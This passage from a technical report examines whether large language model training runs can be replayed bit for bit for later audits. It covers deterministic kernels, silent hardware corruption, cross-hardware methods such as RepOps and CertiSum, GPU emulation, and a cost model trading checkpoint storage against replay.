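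DeepSeek sums the gradients of its experts differently. The GPUs first exchange their contributions, and each GPU then adds up its share locally in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did this to avoid accumulating rounding errors, but it also means the order of addition doesn't depend on the network. The GPUs round these gradients stochastically to 16 bits before sending them, so a bitwise replay would also have to reproduce those random draws.

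The last common source of variation is automatic kernel selection. Many libraries time several kernels at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which is called autotuning. If two kernels are almost equally fast, a small fluctuation in timing can change which one the library picks. ByteDance turns autotuning off for matrix products. Compilers can also introduce variation, because they may rearrange arithmetic to make it faster. DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in TileLang, a programming language for GPUs, and disables such optimizations by default. Programmers can also specify the memory layouts that affect the order of addition.

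### Replay at Google and ByteDance

By 2022, Google could resume training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, from any checkpoint and get bitwise identical results, according to *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Google did this by tightly controlling its whole hardware and software stack, which Zhou and colleagues consider rare outside such custom-built systems. In 2023, Google reported using deterministic replay on Gemini 1.0 to find incorrect calculations. Zheng and colleagues note that it was seeing hardware errors of this kind every one to two weeks.

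*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later run on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. Whenever a step's metrics looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated the step and compared checksums from each chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would mean about 250 replays and 15 confirmed corruptions. Unusual data or the training process itself presumably triggered most of the other replays.

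On earlier runs, Google could spend many hours finding a faulty machine and then had to redo a large number of steps. With immediate replay, finding one took a few minutes. About 4.5% of all steps computed in the Gemini 2.5 run were replays and rollbacks for debugging the model, so repeating work is a normal part of training at this scale.

The Gemini 2.5 run would still be awkward to replay in full. Hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour, and the system then continued with fewer groups of chips until the failed group recovered. Dividing the work among fewer chips normally changes how the gradients are grouped. Unless the software keeps the grouping fixed, a replay that crosses an interruption has to change its layout at the same step as the original run.

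ByteDance uses replay to diagnose loss spikes and unexplained crashes. Its system, SDCHunter, restores the latest checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, which train on identical data. It then compares hashes of the numbers that pass between successive parts of the model. Healthy machines produce matching hashes. If the two halves disagree, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines to find which is wrong. It replays fewer than 100 steps, and training can resume within an hour. Zheng and colleagues tested it with models of 50 and 150 billion parameters on 128 and 512 GPUs.

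ByteDance keeps its deterministic settings on throughout normal training. If a developer turned them on only for the replay, the replay would use different kernels and a different reduction order from the original run, and would almost certainly not match it.

A run is hard to repeat exactly on a smaller cluster. Zheng and colleagues compared training on 64 and 128 GPUs and found that changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did, because the software chose different kernels and divided the work differently. A smaller cluster therefore has to reproduce the original grouping of the work, as Open-1B's software does.

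An auditor would have a harder job than Google or ByteDance. Google repeats a step immediately, and ByteDance repeats the steps since its latest checkpoint. Both use the same kind of machine and the same software as the original run, which an auditor who arrives years later may not have.

### Custom code and race conditions

The standard determinism switches work only on software that supports them. AMD's guide to its Primus training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, warns that its two main switches don't affect the special kernels for DeepSeek-V4, so the model could still give different results from one run to the next with both switches on. AMD traced the differences to the backward passes of attention, where the kernels used atomic additions, and of a component that links the model's layers.

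AMD's test used an eight-layer version of the model and compared the printed losses of two runs. Like Argonne National Laboratory's 50-step test, this is a weaker check than comparing hashes of the full state. AMD also keeps a test that fails whenever someone adds a new kernel option without checking it for determinism. This is useful because a single new kernel can break the replay of every later step.

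OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues built for ByteDance, compares two runs operation by operation and reports the first place where their bits differ. It fixes the random numbers, the data order, the library kernels and the communication pattern. It does not fix the timing of custom code, on the principle that a correct kernel should give the same bits whatever the timing. Under this principle, a kernel that adds numbers in the order they arrive counts as faulty even if it is accurate.

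A race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first, can remain after a developer has fixed everything else. ByteDance had one in a run on roughly a thousand GPUs. About 3,000 steps in, an alert reported an unusual gradient norm. Experienced engineers spent five days rerunning the job and swapping kernels without finding the cause. The race was in the backward pass of the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, and it corrupted a few rows when a rare pattern of tokens appeared. The corruption began on one GPU at step 3,080, when the loss still exactly matched that of a correct run. At step 3,081, the two losses differed by 0.00001.

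An honest developer whose training code has a race condition could fail an exact replay. Keeping the old code is enough to replay a consistent error, like the one in Open-1B's attention kernel, but a race may turn out differently the second time. The best protection is to look for races during training. OpGuard has helped diagnose 20 problems in ByteDance's production training, some of them caused by races.

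Exact comparison can also raise false alarms. In one of ByteDance's main training programs, engineers found five mismatches that had no effect on the model. Three were in padding, the unused space at the end of a block of numbers, and two were in records of the random-number state. A developer that hashes the full training state should therefore leave out padding or fill it with a fixed value first.

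OpGuard's own fingerprints are a reasonable choice for catching accidents, but they are not suitable for an audit in which the developer might cheat. They use XOR, which is fast but can let two changes cancel each other out, so an auditor needs a cryptographic hash instead.

### Why the reported slowdowns differ

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training at ByteDance changes the time per step by less than 0.01%. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its kernels as minimal. AMD, however, recommends deterministic mode only for debugging and validation because it slows training. The table lists the main settings in AMD's guide and the trade-off each involves.

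| Setting | What the run gives up |
|---|---|
| GPUs always combine their results around a ring | Faster patterns that suit the network |
| The matrix library uses no atomic additions | Faster matrix products |
| The Transformer Engine library uses only deterministic kernels | Faster versions of the same operations |
| PyTorch's compiler stays off | Kernels that combine several operations |
| Autotuning stays off | The fastest kernel for each matrix size |

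vLLM's instructions for repeatable reinforcement learning also include the first and third settings, along with one that fixes the scratch memory of NVIDIA's matrix library.

Much of the disagreement about overhead comes from comparing different kinds of engineering. AMD's switches turn off fast kernels and use whatever deterministic version already exists. DeepSeek and ByteDance wrote new kernels that are both fast and deterministic. Their overhead looks small partly because it is measured as time per step, which excludes the months of specialist work that such kernels may require.

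AMD's recipe for DeepSeek-V4 is an extreme case. It replaces the usual attention kernel with a basic version that stores a score for every pair of tokens. Each attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism that run side by side) stores about 17 million scores for a text of 4,096 tokens, and would store a trillion for a text of one million tokens, the length DeepSeek-V4 supports. AMD says the recipe fits in memory only for short texts and is meant for checking correctness, not for training.

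Fixing the reduction order tends to slow pretraining less than text generation. Pretraining uses large batches that can keep a GPU busy without splitting each sum among processors, whereas text generation often uses small batches, where splitting helps most. The 34% slowdown that LMSYS measured in text generation also came mostly from unoptimized batch-invariant kernels, which a replay of stored training batches doesn't need.

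Some figures include the cost of checking the results, which is separate from the cost of making them repeatable. Zheng and colleagues measured how much hashing the intermediate results slowed training:

- Hashing only where GPUs exchange data added 4.3%.
- Hashing after every layer added 36.6%.
- Hashing after every kernel added 683.9%, which makes a step almost eight times as long.

The cost of hashing Open-1B's full state once per step falls between the first two figures.

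The papers on the two ByteDance systems differ on the overhead of determinism because they define it differently. Zhou and colleagues mean determinism across the full stack, including the scheduling of every thread, which they say would add too much overhead for production, if it is feasible at all. SDCHunter fixes the order of additions and messages but does not control thread scheduling. This adds almost no overhead and is enough for bitwise replay if the kernels contain no races.

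ByteDance's figure is the most relevant one for a large developer because it comes from production training. Another company may not get the same result just by turning on a few settings. A developer with custom kernels might lose a lot of speed at first or have to rewrite them. But ByteDance's normalized debugging time fell by 70%, which gives developers a reason to make training deterministic even if nobody audits them.

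### Faulty chips

A deterministic program gives the same result every time only if the hardware calculates correctly. Faulty hardware can produce a wrong result without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. GPUs have error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs many changes to stored numbers, but it cannot detect an arithmetic mistake because it stores whatever result the processor computes.

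Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and 13 had disrupted training runs. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU started producing errors, its error rate usually rose.

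The faults often appeared only under specific conditions. The researchers examined four GPUs that made mistakes in matrix multiplication. All four calculated correctly in the two 16-bit formats common in AI training but made errors in other formats, mostly 32-bit and 64-bit. Some GPUs failed only with numbers in a certain range. This helps explain why standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, and why ByteDance replays the actual training data instead.

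A hardware fault may not recur when a run is replayed, even on the same cluster. Engineers once started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Six had loss spikes, and the spikes did not always come at the same step. Across all the defective GPUs, the share of replays that produced a wrong result ranged from 100% to one in a hundred million. On two of the GPUs, recording many intermediate results made the fault harder to reproduce because it lowered the error rate, probably by changing the timing inside the chip.

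Errors like these can stay in a training run permanently. When Zheng and colleagues inserted errors, watching the loss caught only 16% of them, on average 127 steps later. SDCHunter caught 91% within about three steps. Google's immediate replays can also miss errors. They cover only steps with suspicious metrics, so the effect of an error that barely changes the metrics stays in the model.

The true rate of such errors is hard to know because published figures count only the ones someone noticed. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs, and attributed roughly 1.4% of the failures to silent data corruption in GPUs. That is about one corruption every eight days, close to Google's figure of one every one to two weeks.

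### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a faulty GPU altered step 130 in the earlier example, in which the developer kept checkpoints at steps 100 and 200. A replay on healthy machines matches the original run through step 129, then diverges at step 130 because it calculates that step correctly. An auditor who wanted step 137 would get weights that the original run never had. The checkpoint at step 200 still holds the original run's state, but the states from step 130 to step 199 are lost unless someone can reproduce the fault exactly.

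If the developer hashed every step, the auditor can see that the replay is reliable only up to step 129. If the developer kept only the checkpoints, the auditor finds a mismatch at step 200 and cannot tell which of the previous hundred steps caused it. The regenerated weights for step 110 would be correct, but the auditor could not confirm this from the record.

Long replay intervals make the problem worse. If each step has an independent chance p of corruption, the chance that an interval of n steps contains none is:

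chance of a clean interval = (1 − p)^n

In the Gemini 2.5 run, confirmed corruptions affected about 0.015% of steps. A developer with the same rate that noticed none of them could replay 98.5% of its 100-step intervals to the end, 86% of its 1,000-step intervals, and 47% of its 5,000-step intervals. These shares should be higher on a smaller cluster, because fewer chips can fail. A developer can avoid most failed replays by catching errors early and redoing the affected steps, as Google does. If it finds a corrupted step too late to redo it, it can immediately save a full-state checkpoint so that later replays can start from there.

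A mismatch between the replay and the developer's record does not prove dishonesty. The auditor's own machine may be faulty, so the first step is to repeat the replay on different hardware of the same kind. If the two replays disagree, the problem lies in the auditor's equipment or in software that is not fully deterministic. If they agree with each other but not with the developer's record, the cause could be a faulty chip, a race condition or an unlogged change in the original run, or a false record.

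The size of the difference isn't enough to tell which of these it was. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs produced errors smaller than 0.001, and another produced errors in the thousands. Testing the suspect GPU may not help either, since the error might recur only once in millions of attempts, and the developer may have replaced the GPU by the time of an audit. Alerts, hashes and repair records from the time of the run are more useful.

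The number of mismatches also helps identify their cause. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour and a chip corrupts the run once every one or two weeks, about one interval in 170 to 340 will fail to replay. The real share could be higher, because some corruption goes unnoticed. But if a tenth of the intervals failed, faulty chips would be an unlikely explanation, and the auditor should look for nondeterministic software or a record that doesn't match the run.

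## Can the run still be replayed on other hardware, or after years of software updates?

An ordinary training run probably won't replay bit for bit on a different kind of GPU or with newer software. Five years later, an auditor may find that the developer has sold the GPUs and that nobody maintains the old libraries. The developer can prepare by keeping the old equipment, or by training in a way that lets other machines produce the same bits. If it did neither, the auditor would have to emulate the old GPU on a new machine, which researchers have so far done only for parts of the computation.

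### What the software guarantees

According to its documentation, last updated in May 2026, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms, and a CPU and a GPU may give different results from the same seed. These limits remain in PyTorch's deterministic mode, whose guarantee covers one release on one platform (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*).

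The vendors' math libraries mostly have similar limits:

- cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix products, gives the same bits on every run for one version of the CUDA toolkit, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of multiprocessors. A thread on NVIDIA's forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes this rule from the documentation, which excludes other toolkit versions.
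- cuBLASDx lets programmers build matrix products into their own kernels. NVIDIA warns that the bits may change with the GPU architecture, the number of threads or the layout of the matrices in memory.
- oneMKL is Intel's math library. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* promises identical bits from run to run only in special modes and under certain conditions. According to Yang and colleagues, the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads all have to stay the same.
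- CUB, a library for basic GPU operations such as sums, is an exception. NVIDIA offers a setting that guarantees the same result on different GPUs, but it applies to sums and similar reductions, not to matrix products.

Some updates preserve the bits even without a guarantee. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on A100 GPUs with different CUDA versions. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical bits in all 29 sampled layers. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5%, which Cankaya attributes to changes in how cuBLAS selects kernels. An auditor can't tell from the version numbers whether an update changes the bits, so they have to test it.

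An update can also change results by fixing a bug. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLAS sometimes leaves the last few terms out of a long sum. Multiplying two matrices of ones with 8,648 terms in each sum should give 8,648 everywhere, but version 13.1 on a GB300 GPU gave 8,640. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* dates the error to version 12.6.3 and lists a fix. If a run used the faulty code, a replay with the patched library would compute those products correctly and no longer match the original. The bug affected only 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes on a GB300, and PyTorch's usual matrix multiplication never uses the affected algorithm. Still, the bug shows why the record has to give library versions down to the patch.

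Yang and colleagues point out that a graphics driver update can change a program's arithmetic even if the program itself stays the same. This can happen when a program ships GPU code in an intermediate form, which the driver turns into machine code when the program starts. Storing the finished machine code avoids the problem, but that code usually runs on only one generation of GPU.

The cluster size may also change, and low-precision training is especially sensitive to that. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (*CertiSum*, 2026) spread an 8-billion-parameter model over four GPUs instead of two. This changed 18 times as many of its next-token predictions in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16, the 16-bit format that many developers use.

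### How different chips round

Fixing the software isn't enough, because some of the rounding depends on the chip's circuits and on the instructions it offers.

Training programs constantly compute a × b + c. A chip can do this in a single step called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, or it can multiply and then add, which rounds twice. Suppose a machine that keeps four significant digits computes 1.001 × 1.001 − 1.002. A fused operation subtracts 1.002 from the exact product, 1.002001, and returns 0.000001. Separate operations round the product to 1.002 first and return 0. Compilers fuse operations where it seems useful, and which operations they fuse depends on the chip.

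Chips also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, which are too close to zero for the normal format (below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic) and are stored with fewer significant digits. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. Exponentials and square roots can differ too, because NVIDIA GPUs look them up in built-in tables that vary between generations. Cankaya found that the results can be off by up to two units in the last binary digit.

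Most of the arithmetic in training happens in tensor cores, the circuits in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of numbers. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) notes that circuits of this kind don't comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and that their results differ between GPU generations. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how tensor cores add, so researchers work it out by testing them with carefully chosen numbers.

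*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) found that a tensor core aligns a group of numbers with the largest one, cuts off the digits that no longer fit, and adds what remains. For 16-bit inputs, Ampere GPUs such as the A100 add eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The later Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, add all 16 at once and keep one more bit. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites earlier measurements of 24 bits for the V100, 25 for the A100 and 26 for the H100. *Hawkeye* reports one bit fewer for both the A100 and the H100, so the difference between them is the same.

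They illustrate the problem with one small product of two lists of numbers:

(65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65,504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001)

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S, an Ada Lovelace GPU, returns 0 because the smallest amount its tensor core can hold next to 65,504 is about 0.00195. It therefore drops both 0.001s before the large numbers cancel.

The A100's result is harder to explain, because Badash and colleagues found the same structure in the tensor cores of both generations, and their model of the A100 also gives 0 if all four products go into one group. The A100 must have added the small products separately from the large ones, so the software that arranged the numbers probably contributed to the difference. An auditor therefore needs to know both how the chip adds numbers and how the library arranges them.

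Differences like these add up quickly in training. Rhyner and colleagues trained the same model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with each vendor's own matrix kernels, from identical starting states and on identical batches. The losses already differed at the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest differences were 13% and 20%, respectively.

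### Preserving the original machines and software

The most direct remedy is for the developer to save a software image (a file containing the system libraries, the CUDA toolkit, PyTorch and the compiled kernels) and keep some of the original GPUs. The auditor needs the same model of GPU but not necessarily the same cards. Cankaya rented A100s from two cloud companies and got identical bits with the same software, although the cards came in different physical versions. Minor firmware differences had no effect either.

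Cankaya tested text generation, which doesn't include the backward pass or the exchange of gradients. But the replays at Google and ByteDance show that the same approach works for training, as long as the kernels are deterministic.

A software image can easily be incomplete. A standard container image leaves out the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine, so the developer has to archive the driver separately. The image may also lack files that the program downloads or compiles when it starts, including the saved results of autotuning. The best way to find missing pieces is to replay an interval from the archived copy alone, on a machine without internet access, while the original cluster still exists.

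The number of GPUs is a bigger obstacle. With ordinary training software, exactly replaying a run that used 10,000 GPUs may require 10,000 GPUs of the same model. Hardly anyone will keep a cluster that size for audits after it has become obsolete. If the software can use fewer GPUs and still add numbers in the same groups as the original run, keeping a small number of GPUs is enough, although each step takes longer.

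Old GPUs also break down, so a developer should keep spares and regularly test them by replaying an interval with a known result. Preservation doesn't slow down training and works for models of any size, but only for as long as the hardware lasts. Nobody seems to have published a multi-year test of it.

### Open-1B: the same bits on any machine

A developer can instead make the arithmetic independent of the machine. Donaghy and colleagues did this with RepOps, a library that produces the same bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order on every machine, never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and uses a counter-based generator for random numbers. It generally has to adopt the behavior of the least capable chip it supports. For example, Apple GPUs turn subnormal numbers into zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

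Open-1B also avoids much of the rounding by using integers. It multiplies most of its matrices as 8-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers, which gives the same total in any order. The backward pass of attention uses 16-bit floating-point numbers but accumulates part of the gradient in a 64-bit fixed-point format, where addition works as it does for integers.

The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 48 H100 GPUs, in six machines of eight. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash at each of the 80,957 steps. They also released a program that replays the work of the whole cluster on a single device, which can be an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple computer. For a step in the main phase of training, it works as follows:

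1. The device processes the six small batches that the first GPU handled, one after another, and averages their gradients.
2. It does the same for the other seven GPUs of the first machine, adding each gradient to a running total in order, and divides the total by eight.
3. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six results in the pattern the cluster used: ((m1 + m2) + (m3 + m4)) + (m5 + m6).
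4. It divides by six, applies the optimizer and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

The device never has to hold all 48 gradients at once, but it does have to compute them all. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes per step in the main phase and 2.4 years for the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps.

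Checking one step can take much longer than 15 minutes, because the auditor must first recompute every step since the last checkpoint. Recomputing a complete interval between checkpoints would take about 25 hours on one H100, and the run has about 810 intervals.

### The price of Open-1B's arithmetic

RepOps made training much slower. The table compares it with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model, leaving out the time for hashing.

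| Software | One machine, tokens per second | Six machines, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 (6.8 times slower) | 217,500 (5.2 times slower) |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 129,100 (8.8 times slower) |

The gap is smaller on six machines mainly because PyTorch loses more of its speed on the cluster's slow network. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, Open-1B processed 169,400 tokens per second and was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Training took 27.8 days and would have taken about four at PyTorch's speed.

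Most of the slowdown comes from the kernels, not from communication. On one machine, where no gradients cross the network, RepOps reached 5.9% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed, compared with 40.5% for PyTorch. In a separate test across six machines, adding gradients in a fixed order took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's standard method. The extra 2 seconds is a small part of a 28-second step.

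The low precision probably also made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss differed by about 0.2 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) from that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. If the PyTorch version had the lower loss, as one would expect, Open-1B gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on a typical prediction. This gap is an indirect result of reproducible arithmetic, since Donaghy and colleagues chose 8-bit training because their reproducible 16-bit kernels were so slow.

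All of them work at Gensyn, a company that sells verification technology, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such audits are practical. They released the data, checkpoints, training code and audit program, but call the RepOps library proprietary. An auditor should insist on seeing its source code, because a run would replay exactly even if the library contained a bug or a hidden change. Someone will also have to adapt RepOps to future chips. The CPU version offers some protection, since ordinary processors are likely to keep following the IEEE standard.

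Open-1B is the strongest demonstration of cross-hardware reproducibility because it covers a complete pretraining run. But it is a very small model by current standards, and most large developers could not afford a fivefold increase in computing costs.

### Sums that do not round

CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues released in November 2026, gives the same bits on different chips with much less overhead. Its matrix products use MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives each block of 32 numbers a shared power-of-two scale. Every number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times its scale. Counted in halves, these multipliers are whole numbers from −12 to 12, so the product of any two is a whole number from −144 to 144.

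GPUs usually add such products in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which can exactly represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216). If all blocks had the same scale, a sum of 116,000 products could not exceed that limit. No addition would need rounding, so every chip would get the same answer, whatever order it added the products in.

In practice the scales differ, and some sums need more digits. CertiSum therefore checks each sum before accepting the GPU's fast result. If a and b are the two rows of numbers to multiply, in whole-number units, the result is exact whenever:

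(sum of all |a|) × (largest |b|) < 2²⁴

CertiSum collects both quantities while converting the numbers to four bits, so the check adds little computation. If it fails, CertiSum runs stricter checks that take more computation, and recomputes the sum exactly if those also fail. On web text, 99.2% of the results fit in the available 24 bits. The checks rarely succeed for attention and for most weight gradients, so CertiSum uses slower exact kernels for those from the start.

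Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using one GPU and then four. The losses, the fingerprints at each step and the final hashes of the weights and optimizer state all matched. In another test on the AMD hardware, every 40 steps they changed the number of GPUs or how the GPUs shared the work, and the results still matched a run on a single GPU. An auditor could therefore replay a run on a smaller cluster than the developer used.

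For larger inputs, CertiSum made each step 12 to 61% slower than the same 4-bit training without exact sums, but still at least as fast as 16-bit training. With CertiSum, steps on computer code took 16 to 22% longer than steps on web text because fewer sums passed the quick checks.

An exact sum has only one correct answer, so a future chip could reproduce it without imitating today's chips. This makes CertiSum the most promising method for replays many years later. But the experiments only briefly continued training an existing model, on at most four GPUs, so they don't show that the method works for a large pretraining run. CertiSum also depends on low precision, and the researchers expect 8-bit numbers to need the slower kernels more often.

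*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for text generation. Its kernels convert 16-bit weights to 32 bits and add the products with standard IEEE arithmetic, in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. The model's linear layers, which perform its main matrix multiplications, produced identical outputs on Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs. The researchers did not apply the method to training.

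### Logging rounding decisions

Two different GPUs can also produce identical results if one records how it rounded and the other follows that record. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round the result of each operation to 32 bits. The 64-bit results may differ in their last digits between GPUs, but rounding usually removes the difference.

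Rounding fails to make two GPUs' results match when the results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the program rounds to whole numbers. The developer's GPU computes 2.4999 and rounds it to 2, while the auditor's GPU computes 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. To prevent this, the developer logs that the result was rounded down, and the auditor's program follows the log and rounds down too.

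Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors, though. If the developer's GPU computed 3.0001 and rounded it down to 3, an auditor's GPU that computed 2.9999 and copied that decision would round down to 2. The developer therefore logs a decision only when the result is far enough from the nearest number in the rounded format. For the operations the researchers tested, a distance of slightly more than a quarter of the gap between neighboring numbers was enough.

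Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but only for small models: an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. *Hawkeye*, which shares two authors with their paper, criticizes the storage needed for the rounding log. The 64-bit arithmetic may be a bigger problem for large developers, who increasingly train in 8 or even 4 bits because it is much faster.

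### Emulating the old GPU

If the developer used ordinary kernels and the old GPUs are gone, the auditor can try to imitate them in software. Badash and colleagues built simulators by testing real tensor cores. To find out how many digits a tensor core keeps, they had it add 1, −1 and a tiny number, 2⁻ᶜ. The 1 and −1 cancel, so the result is the tiny number if the tensor core kept it and zero if it did not. On an A100-type GPU, the tensor core kept numbers as small as 2⁻²⁴. They used similar tests to find the order in which it adds, how it rounds and how it handles subnormal numbers. The simulators matched real GPUs on all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices.

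The simulators are very slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, the arithmetic for one training step of a model like Open-1B would take six to eight months. Badash and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because an auditor has to repeat a computation only once, and that a GPU version of the simulator could be faster. So far, they have simulated only matrix multiplication and have not built the simulators into a complete model.

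Khattak and Mikaitis made similar models of NVIDIA tensor cores and checked them against real GPUs on ten million random inputs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* extends their software to three generations of AMD GPUs. These models, too, are of single operations, so to replay a full matrix product, the auditor must also know how the library divided it into pieces.

Yang and colleagues recovered this information for cuBLAS, whose code NVIDIA doesn't publish. They placed 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number at different positions in a row of zeros. The tiny number disappears if the GPU adds it to a group that contains only one of the large numbers, but remains if the large numbers cancel in another group. By moving the large pair along the row, they found, for example, that a GB300 split a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192. They then wrote their own kernels that add in the same order.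 Apart from the bug described above, these gave the same bits as cuBLAS for every matrix shape they tested on the H100, GB200 and GB300. For large matrices, the new kernels reached 56 to 93% of cuBLAS's speed, which is fast enough for a replay.

But Yang and colleagues compared the two libraries on the same GPU in each test, so they did not test whether a new GPU can reproduce an old one's results this way. Matching the old GPU's order of addition may not be enough, because the new GPU's tensor cores can round differently.

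Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has come closest to emulating a whole language model. The emulator runs on a CPU and reproduces the GPU's tensor cores, the order of addition, the compiler's fused operations and the built-in function tables. One table takes up 4 gigabytes because it stores the GPU's answer for every possible 32-bit input to the exponential function. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the emulator matched every bit of the feed-forward layers on four types of GPU. It also matched all 71 million values compared in an attention layer. The work covers only text generation, so an emulator for training would still need the backward pass, the optimizer and the exchange of gradients.

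If the original kernels used atomic additions, the order of addition depended on timing, and an auditor cannot recover it through emulation, even with a perfect model of the chip. Emulation also requires measurements from the original type of GPU, including its function tables. A developer that wants to keep emulation possible should use deterministic kernels and make these measurements before it retires the hardware.

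## What does replay cost compared with storing the checkpoints?

Replay is usually much cheaper than storing every state. At the prices assumed below, keeping every state of Open-1B for five years would cost about 16 times as much as training the model did. For a recent model with about a trillion parameters, storage would cost about 165 times as much as training. No developer will do that, so developers have to decide how many full-state checkpoints to keep, which depends mostly on how many states auditors will ask for.

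### A simple cost model

Suppose a run has N steps and the developer keeps a full-state checkpoint every k steps. The total cost is:

total = (N/k) × B × p × Y + Q × c × (k − 1)/2

The first term is the storage cost, where N/k is the number of checkpoints, B is the size of each one, p is the price of storing one byte for a year, and Y is the number of years. The second term is the replay cost, where Q is the number of states that auditors request, c is the cost of replaying one step, and (k − 1)/2 is the average number of steps from a randomly chosen step back to the last checkpoint.

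Doubling k halves the storage bill and roughly doubles the replay bill. To find the cheapest interval, set the derivative of the total with respect to k to zero:

−NBpY/k² + Qc/2 = 0
k = √(2NBpY / (Qc))

At this interval, the developer spends practically the same amount on storage as on replay. The formula is easier to use with storage measured in replayed steps. Let r = BpY/c, which is the number of steps the developer could replay for the price of keeping one checkpoint for the whole period. Then:

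k = √(2Nr/Q)

A rough forecast of Q is good enough because the best interval shrinks only with the square root of Q. With a hundred times as many requests, the best interval is a tenth as long. Using an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by about 25%.

DeepSeek also trades storage against recomputation when it serves its models to users. Many requests begin with the same text, so its software can reuse stored intermediate results instead of processing that text again. *DeepSeek-V4* lists three options for the bulkiest of these results: store all of them, store none, or store them at regular intervals and recompute the rest from the last stored point. Storing all of them uses the disks inefficiently because each request reads only a small part of what the system wrote.

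### Open-1B

With 16-bit weights and two 32-bit running averages, Open-1B's state takes up 10 bytes per parameter, or 16.1 gigabytes. (Many developers also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which would make the state 12 bytes per parameter, or 19 gigabytes.) All 80,957 states would fill 1,300 terabytes. Donaghy and colleagues saved one in every hundred, which takes 13 terabytes.

Including hashing, a typical step in the main phase took 28 seconds on 48 H100 GPUs, or 0.37 GPU-hours. With checkpoints stored every 100 steps, an average request takes 23 minutes on the original cluster and uses 18.5 GPU-hours.

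Prices vary widely between providers and contracts. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained mostly on A100 GPUs, assumes €2 per GPU-hour. The calculations here use $3 per GPU-hour for the newer H100 and $20 per terabyte per month for storage that can be read immediately. Both are round numbers, which readers can replace in the formula with more accurate ones.

At these prices, a replayed step costs $1.12 and an average request costs $55. Storing every hundredth state costs about $3,100 a year, while storing every state costs $313,000 a year. The whole training run used about 32,000 GPU-hours, worth $96,000. Keeping one checkpoint for five years costs as much as replaying about 17 steps, so r = 17.

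Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would be the cheapest choice if auditors made about 280 requests in five years. For ten requests, the cheapest interval is about 530 steps, which costs $5,900 in total, compared with $16,200 for an interval of 100 steps. However, a short interval suits the plan to have volunteers check single steps.

The time per step also changes during the run. Open-1B's batches doubled in size for the last tenth of the data, and each step then took 47 seconds. The best checkpoint interval in that phase is about 23% shorter.

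### A model with about a trillion parameters

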